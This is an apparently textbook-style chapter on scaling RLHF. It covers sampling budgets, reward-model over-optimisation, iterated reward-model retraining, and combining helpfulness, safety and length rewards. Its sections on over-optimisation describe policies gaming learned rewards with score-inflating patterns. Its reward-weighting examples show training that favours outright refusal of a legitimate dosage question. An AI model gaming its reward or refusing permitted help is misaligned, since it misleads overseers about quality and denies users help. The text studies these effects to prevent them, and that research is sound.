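A team training online with a learned reward can add data or compute in six ways. It can sample more answers per prompt, such as 16 answers to the headache question instead of one. It can use a larger reward model or a larger policy. Labellers can compare more answers before training starts, and the run can take more optimisation steps, on the same prompts or on new ones. The team can also pause training, collect labels on the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model. Some of these options help much more than others, and extra steps can make the answers worse.

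### An early sceptical result

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to measure these returns, using policies and reward models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. All the rewards came from learned models, which were trained on human preferences for chat and on right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and programming. The right-or-wrong labels covered well over half of the data.

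The table gives accuracy in percent for the 9-billion-parameter policy. GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench programming and MMLU general knowledge.

| Training | Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
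| GRPO | 9 billion | 4 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| PPO | 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 32 billion | 4 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 9 billion | 16 | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
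| GRPO | 32 billion | 16 | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

With PPO, going from 4 to 16 answers per prompt added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Switching to the larger reward model while keeping 4 answers added 1.2 points. In a comparison of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers, most of the improvement came between 1 and 4. The table has no error margins, so gaps of a few tenths mean little, including those between PPO and GRPO, which never exceed 0.3 on average.

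The larger reward model helped with reasoning but not with general chat. On AlignBench, which tests general chat, policies trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with the larger one, and sampling 16 answers lowered the score markedly. Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model may fit the noise in human preferences.

They also used the reward models without training the policy, by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-$N$). This raised accuracy on reasoning much more than PPO training with $N$ answers per prompt did. Selecting answers with the reward models evidently gave better results than using the same models to train the policy, so some of the shortfall comes from the policy training rather than the reward.

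The most discouraging finding was that larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, which is a little strong, because a larger policy starts from a higher score and has less room to improve. The largest policy was also learning from a reward model a sixth of its size, whereas NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano was about seven times larger than the policy. The result is a reason not to keep an old reward model as the policy grows, but it doesn't show that large policies gain little from RLHF in general.

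*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that, across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models learn more efficiently in reinforcement learning on mathematics, though the gains diminish with size. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first because it could take more training steps.

### Compute goes further with a reliable reward

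Later work has changed the picture most for the number of answers per prompt. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to find out how to divide a sampling budget. They write the budget as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, $n$ the number of answers to each, and $M$ the number of updates. With a small budget, a small $n$ was best. Runs with a small $n$ improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with a larger $n$ kept improving, so the best $n$ rose with the budget. On a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems it rose to 512, and even 2,048 answers brought nothing more. On hard problems it levelled off sooner, since most of the extra answers went to problems the model never solved. With only 500 training problems, 512 answers led to overfitting.

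Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of a large $n$ to interference between problems: an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. In runs with few answers per problem, the model ended up almost never solving some problems that it had initially solved a third of the time. More answers per problem made progress more even across problems.

That is far from Hou and colleagues' plateau at four to eight answers, but it doesn't refute their result. Cheng and colleagues used verifiable rewards and mostly GRPO, although the same trend appeared with PPO. They also raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which worked better than keeping it constant. The early plateau could therefore come from noise in the learned reward or from the training recipe, and experiments without a reward model can't show which.

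For total compute, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the limit the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ now sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a limit of 60%, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1,000 GPU-hours. The gain is 10 points after 500 hours, 15 after 1,000 and 20 after 2,000, so each of these two doublings adds 5 points. The next two add 4 and 2.7 points.

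A team that stops at 2,000 hours would see no sign of the limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that most runs end long before the plateau, and that until then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, its predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute already spent, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Small trials can also mislead, because a method that leads at low compute may have a lower limit $A$.

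These curves flatten but don't turn down. With a learned reward, more training can make the answers worse.

### Extra steps and over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

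The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-$n$ and for PPO, the fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

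In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the damage that builds up with distance. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.) The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO. At the PPO peak, the gold score equals $\beta d$.

The peak for PPO is very sensitive to $\beta$. The table uses invented values, with $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout. KL is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

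| KL from the start | Gold score, $\beta = 0.20$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.90 (peak) | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 (near the peak) |
| 150 | −0.01 | 1.52 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter raises the best score by about 70% and lets the policy move about five times as far in KL before the score declines. A larger reward model has this kind of effect, because in the PPO runs $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew, while one value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward-model size. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Hou and colleagues later found, with larger models, that the bigger policy again gained less.

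Best-of-$n$ involves no training and no critic, yet its gold score also rises and then falls. The learned reward therefore causes over-optimisation, and switching from PPO to GRPO would not prevent it. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score PPO could reach at a given KL distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

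The best-of-$n$ formula, fitted on up to 1,000 samples, predicted the results for up to 60,000. The experiment's main weakness is the gold model. It belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, and the experiment can't detect cases where the labels differ from what people want.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. A PPO run should therefore have a best stopping point, and large runs do seem to have one. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on ByteDance models with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They added five million new prompts to their original one million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

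Shen and colleagues' reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, either a known solution or the best of several attempts by the fine-tuned model. It scored the policy's answer higher on about 90% of the new prompts. Shen and colleagues read those answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. The problem was more common and more severe among answers with higher scores. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and started training with coding and mathematics. Together, these changes raised the overall score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points compared with PPO on the original prompts.

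Hou and colleagues also saw little benefit from more prompts. They used over 200,000, but accuracy on reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off while the reward kept climbing. A rising reward therefore does not justify continuing a run. The team needs a separate measure of quality, and it should keep earlier versions of the policy so it can return to the best one.

### What ten times as many comparisons buy

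Better labels should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that reward models, whatever their size, were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help, as the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, against 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. Hou and colleagues found that, for reward models trained on mathematics, covering more questions helped more than collecting extra solutions to the same ones.

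Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Imagine a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. Labellers compare $M$ pairs, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the starting model. The average gain $\Delta$ in true reward then obeys

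$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget, because a policy that stays within $K$ nats of a model that ignores rewards can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

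The table shows the limit set by the data, in standard deviations, and the KL budget beyond which the data becomes the tighter limit.

| Comparisons | Limit, $p = 1$ | KL budget, $p = 1$ | Limit, $p = 0.001$ | KL budget, $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 million | 5.4 | 14.5 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 million | 5.8 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 9.9 |

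Increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 1 million raises the limit by 9% when $p = 1$ and by about 20% when $p = 0.001$.

The probability $p$ represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. At $p = 1$, any answer that labellers have judged could serve for any prompt. At $p = 0.001$, only one in a thousand could, so most labels are useless for the headache question and collecting more helps more. Nobody can measure $p$ for a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues call it stylised, and their main claim is about the shape of the curve.

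They also show that, for large budgets, a well-chosen set of comparisons guarantees a gain within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound, even when labellers make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The assumption of independent rewards is the least plausible. A real reward model can learn from a few comparisons that listing warning signs is good, and apply this to answers that nobody has compared. In the simplified model, a comparison gives no information about other answers. Real training could therefore exceed the bound, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

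For these, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ reached, with $N$ up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and $M$ itself 57.1%. The first two are too close to separate, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Returns diminish steeply under either curve. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policy, so the results apply to the learned reward but not to PPO or the critic. PPO also uses much more KL than best-of-$n$, so a PPO team can't simply copy the KL budgets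 in the table.

### New labels on the policy's latest answers

All of this assumes that the comparisons come from the start of training. A team can also collect them in rounds. The policy trains for a while, people compare its new answers, a new reward model learns from their judgements, and training resumes. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model:

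$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a single round that covers $d = 10$ ends well past its peak, at 0.39. Two rounds of $d = 5$ give 1.78, and four rounds of $d = 2.5$ give 3.17. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail once the rounds become too short.

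In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic periodically retrained their reward model on new human comparisons. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they did so because the reward model had seen few high-quality answers and judged them poorly. Meta likewise gathered new preference data between successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model in 2023.

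Wolf and colleagues tested the practice under controlled conditions. A 410-million-parameter policy went through four rounds of PPO, with 6,000 steps in each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model played the labeller and compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues varied three decisions:

| Decision | What worked best | What happened otherwise |
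|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the reward model on | All rounds pooled | Using only the latest round, or an equal-sized sample from all rounds, helped less |
| Which reward models to use | The latest alone, if it learned from pooled data | Averaging the models from all rounds gave no clear gain with small reward models and more with larger ones |
| Where the policy restarts | The original fine-tuned model | Continuing from the last policy failed; starting partway between old and new improved steadily but did not catch up |

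After one round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds with the policy restarted each time, it stayed positive at that distance whichever comparisons the reward model used. Pooling comparisons from all rounds gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so part of the benefit of pooling comes from having more labels. But reward models trained only on the latest round also did much better than the first one with no more comparisons, so fresh answers help even without more data.

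The runs that continued from the last policy come closest to Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up from round to round, and they did worst. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Each round had run past its peak, and a better reward model couldn't repair a policy that had already lost most of its variety. The formula might do better if every round stopped before the peak. In the best set-up, the policy returned to its starting point each time, so the rounds improved the reward model but did not move the policy further from that point. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

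Updating more often can save labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter model:

- Offline: collect all the comparisons on the starting model's answers, then train.
- Periodic: retrain the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons.
- Online: adjust both models after every 64 comparisons.
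- Online with exploration: also estimate how uncertain the reward model is, and use this to choose which answers to compare.

The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's results with 200,000. A much larger reward model supplied the labels and also judged the results. The team trained the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method without a critic, so the saving comes from when and how they collected labels. Fresh labels don't account for all of it, because the exploring version also selected its comparisons. Both online versions also added a small constant to every training signal, and performance collapsed partway through training without it.

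Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected their way would match a billion collected offline, but they ran neither experiment. The curves are so flat that a 1,000-fold difference in labels can come from a slightly better policy. In Aouad and colleagues' model at $p = 1$, for example, ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 9%. A small error in either projected curve would also change the 1,000-fold figure greatly.

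### Whether fresh labels escape the limit

Aouad and colleagues' proof doesn't cover repeated rounds, because it assumes that the team chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. In later rounds, the policy writes the answers after learning from earlier labels. But the counting argument still holds, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers however the team chooses the pairs, and if rewards are independent, the policy can't beat the best of those answers.

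Fresh rounds let a team use its comparisons more efficiently. With 100,000 comparisons fixed in advance, the scheme in the proof compares every pair among 447 answers, and by the square-root rule the best of these is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the team can instead match each winner against a new answer, and the labels contain no errors, the same number of comparisons finds the best of 100,001 answers, at about 4.8 standard deviations. That is more than a third higher, but the best answer's score still rises just as slowly as labels are added. The KL limit doesn't change, and under it doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

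In this model, fresh labels delay the limit without removing it, and Wolf and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Real training may avoid the limit, because a reward model can generalise and a trained policy can write answers that the starting model would almost never produce. Four rounds with very small models are too few to rule this out. Even a delay is valuable if the peak comes after the point where the team planned to stop.

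The new labels have to come from outside the loop. In *AERO* (2026), a method for reducing the number of labels needed, several reward models score each pair of answers, and an outside judge labels the pairs on which they disagree. The policy learns from both the reward models' labels and the judge's, but the reward models learn only from the judge's, because training on their own labels would gradually corrupt them.

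More rounds of training don't remove an outside judge's faults. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other over repeated rounds until they share blind spots. If labellers always prefer the answer about headaches with the longest list of warning signs, each new reward model will learn that preference more accurately, and the lists will keep growing.

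## Balancing several goals in one reward

A reward can combine several scores, such as one learned model's score for helpfulness, another's for safety, and a length measure computed with a few lines of code. The team chooses how to combine them. It can give one score more weight, cap another, or count a score only when the answer passes some test. If the team later changes the combination, it has to train the policy again but doesn't have to relabel the preference comparisons.

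This matters most when the goals conflict. Suppose a user writes, "The ibuprofen limit on the packet isn't touching my headache. What dose would a doctor prescribe?" Doctors do sometimes prescribe more than the packet allows, but for some people that much is dangerous. Here are three possible answers:

- Answer E gives the prescription dose and a schedule for taking it.
- Answer F explains that doctors prescribe more only after checking a patient's kidneys, stomach and other medicines, and says whom to call, but gives no figure.
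- Answer G refuses to discuss doses.

### Separate labels for separate goals

A labeller who has to pick the better of two responses must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different labellers will weigh them differently. For *Safe RLHF*, researchers at Peking University had labellers rank the two qualities separately. Labellers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Using PPO with the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its safety much less than training on the separate labels did.

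DPO has no score to adjust, and its pairs record only which answer won. A team that wants a more cautious model therefore has to change the data by adding safety comparisons, dropping other pairs or swapping some winners and losers. This can work well, as Xu and colleagues found when they dropped some of the safety pairs. But changing the data to shift the model's priorities also changes the topics and writing styles that the policy learns from.

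The advantage comes from having separate labels and scores, which methods other than PPO can also use. If labellers recorded helpfulness and safety separately, the team can recompute the winner of each pair under new weights and rerun DPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds a safety limit into DPO. SafeDPO, a later method, does too, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as solving the same constrained problem by supervised learning. However, DPO on a fixed dataset can't apply the new weights to answers that the policy first writes during training.

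### A weighted sum

The simplest design adds the scores together:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for goal $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. With only a helpfulness score $r$ and a harm score $c$, called the cost, the reward becomes $R = r - \nu c$, where $\nu$ is the weight on harm. Suppose E scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for cost, F scores 1.0 and −0.4, and G scores −1.0 and −1.0.

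| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Reward, $\nu = 0.5$ | Reward, $\nu = 2$ | Reward, $\nu = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, gives the dose | 2.0 | 0.6 | **1.7** | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| F, explains without a figure | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.2 | **1.8** | 3.0 |
| G, refuses | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | **4.0** |

E and F tie at $\nu = 1$. Training favours E, the answer with the dose, at lower values of $\nu$ and F, the answer without it, at higher values. Above about 3.3, training favours the refusal over both. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution given earlier divides the reference model's odds of F against E by about 150 when $\nu = 0.5$, and multiplies them by about 22,000 when $\nu = 2$.

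A goal's influence on the combined reward depends on both its weight and how much its score varies between answers. If helpfulness scores typically differ by 2 points and safety scores by 0.2, helpfulness has ten times the influence at equal weights. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music notation into programs, describes this problem for GRPO, which adds the scores before normalising the total. Putting the scores on a common scale before weighting them fixes the problem.

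*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, does this within each group of answers. Liu and colleagues also point out that GRPO discards information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the other answer had earned both points. PPO doesn't lose this information within a group, because it subtracts the critic's prediction instead of dividing by the group's spread. This is a small argument for PPO over standard GRPO when a reward has several parts, although the paper's experiments compare versions of GRPO and don't include PPO.

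### When a smaller weight changes nothing

Weights can also fail because one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving more problems, and in a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while the share of correct answers fell at first.

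Under GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

GRPO's arithmetic explains part of this. If every answer to a problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. The weight scales both those differences and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so it cancels. But this can't be the full explanation, because the same thing happened with Liu and colleagues' own method, which applies the weights after normalising.

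What worked better was a gate, which awards the length point only if the answer is also correct:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table gives the results on AIME in percent.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
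| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the plain reward, the model became brief and less accurate. The gate recovered three to five points of accuracy but allowed more long answers. With the gate, lowering the weight now steadily increased the share of long answers, as intended. These rewards were verifiable and none of the runs used a critic, so the results are about how to combine rewards. A gate that depends on a learned score would be less reliable than one based on a known answer.

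### Llama 2's switch

Meta used a learned gate in 2023 for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model might struggle to learn both when they conflict. Each gives a score between 0 and 1. The combined reward uses only one of them at a time:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

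where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Before PPO uses the result, the software converts it to log-odds, $\log\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, rescales it, and subtracts the KL penalty. Meta found the rescaling important for stability and for keeping the reward in proportion to that penalty.

For the ibuprofen question, the outcome can depend entirely on the tag. The scores here are invented.

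| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined, prompt not tagged | Combined, prompt tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, gives the dose | 0.40 | 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.40 |
| F, explains without a figure | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| G, refuses | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.95** |

Without the tag, E wins because its safety score is above the threshold and is then ignored. With the tag, the refusal wins because helpfulness is ignored. A safety model that partly rewards useful content would reduce the refusal's advantage. Meta made helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety model's training data, which made the model better at ranking two safe answers.

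The threshold also misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above it. If an untagged prompt produces one of those, the policy receives the full helpfulness score for it. Lowering the threshold would let more of them through, and raising it would presumably penalise more safe answers. The reward also jumps at the threshold. If E's safety score rises from 0.149 to 0.151, its reward in log-odds rises from −1.74 to 1.73, so a tiny error by the safety model can decide whether training encourages or discourages the answer.

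OpenAI avoids the jump by multiplying the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward used for safety-related prompts in training GPT-5:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The reward is the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1. A response with a serious violation has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline one loses part of its reward. If response E has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, F has 0.7 and 1, and G has 0.1 and 1, their rewards are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.10. F gets the highest reward, and no one had to classify the question first. The helpfulness score also reflects whether a response offers safe alternatives and a clear explanation, so even a necessary refusal can get a good reward.

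Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training a model either to comply or to refuse. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The version trained with the multiplied reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about equally safe on the rest, and more helpful when its answers were safe. The two versions also learned from different example answers during supervised fine-tuning, so the multiplied reward may not be the only cause of these improvements.

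### A constraint with an adjustable multiplier

With a fixed weight, the team has to guess how much harm one point of helpfulness is worth. *Safe RLHF* has the team set a limit on harm instead, and training finds the weight:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The averages are over prompts and the policy's answers, and the average cost must not exceed $-d$.

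A limit needs a cost with a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide. The researchers therefore had labellers also mark each answer as harmful or harmless. Their cost model's loss has the usual term for ranking pairs, with the more harmful answer as the winner, and another term for each answer:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,c(x,y)\big), \qquad s(y) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful} \\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

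This pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The first cost model put 96% of test answers on the correct side of zero, and the later ones about 85%.

During training, PPO maximises a combined reward with a multiplier $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE):

$$\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

The division keeps the reward from growing with $\lambda$, so the KL penalty keeps its relative strength. The software then adjusts the multiplier, using a running average of recent costs:

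$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[c] + d\big)$$

In the second round of training, the researchers set $d = 3$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting $\lambda$ of 0.5. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit of −3 by 2 points, and $\lambda$ rises to $0.5 \times e^{0.04} \approx 0.52$. If the average then falls to −4, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.51, and helpfulness regains some influence.

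A limit on the average cost still allows some risky answers. Take the ibuprofen question with $d = 0$, and suppose the policy gives E with probability $p$ and F otherwise. The average cost is $0.6p - 0.4(1-p) = p - 0.4$, so the limit allows any $p$ up to 0.4. The average helpfulness is $1 + p$, so, leaving the KL penalty aside, the best policy gives the risky answer E 40% of the time, and $\lambda$ settles at 1, where E and F score the same. Very safe answers to harmless questions can also offset dangerous answers to other questions. The researchers wanted every answer to stay below the limit, but they limited the average instead because the stricter condition was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

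Later methods address this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists two of them. HC-RLHF requires the constraint to hold with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Each round used new labels, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke failures, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier. A better test of the multiplier compares one round of Safe RLHF with PPO using seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal and worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4's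 comparisons still favoured Safe RLHF.

That result supports adjusting the weight during training, with some reservations. The fixed-weight runs tried only seven widely spaced values, which could easily miss a good one. Their formula also lacks the division by $1 + \nu$, so the KL penalty may have been too weak at high weights. Both methods used PPO with learned scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critic or online sampling helped. The method also needs a second learned model to score costs, and estimates of future cost as well as future reward.

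### Rewarding brevity without rewarding bad short answers

The reward usually needs a separate term for length, because a policy can often raise its score by writing more. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano against the generative judge described earlier, most of the added length was in the model's reasoning before its answer. The judge was given only the final answer, so extra reasoning did not lower the reward, even though chat prompts rarely need much of it.

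NVIDIA's remedy compares the length of each answer's reasoning, $\ell_i$, with that of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,(w_i - \bar w)$$

Here $\bar w$ is the group's average weight. Weights range from 1 for the shortest reasoning to 0 for the longest. The software applies the same formula to the length of the final answer. It then adds a bonus of 0.5 to the answer with the shortest reasoning, but only if that answer's base score is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The shortest final answer can receive a similar bonus.

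The example uses only four answers and ignores the terms for the final answer.

| Answer | Base score | Reasoning tokens | Length adjustment | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 200 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 400 | +0.125 | – | 4.125 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 800 | −0.125 | – | 4.375 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1,000 | −0.25 | – | 2.75 |

Answers 1 and 3 are equally good, so the shorter one wins easily. If answer 1 had a base score of 4.0, it would miss the bonus and end with a total of 4.25, just behind answer 3.

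Because the comparison is within a group, answers to a hard question are not penalised overall if they all need long reasoning. The reasoning term can also never separate two answers by more than half a point. However, it ignores how much the reasoning lengths differ. If the four answers had used between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the shortest would still gain half a point on the longest.

NVIDIA reports that with the adjustment and the bonus together, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The training used GRPO, so the result shows that length terms work with a learned reward whether or not there is a critic.

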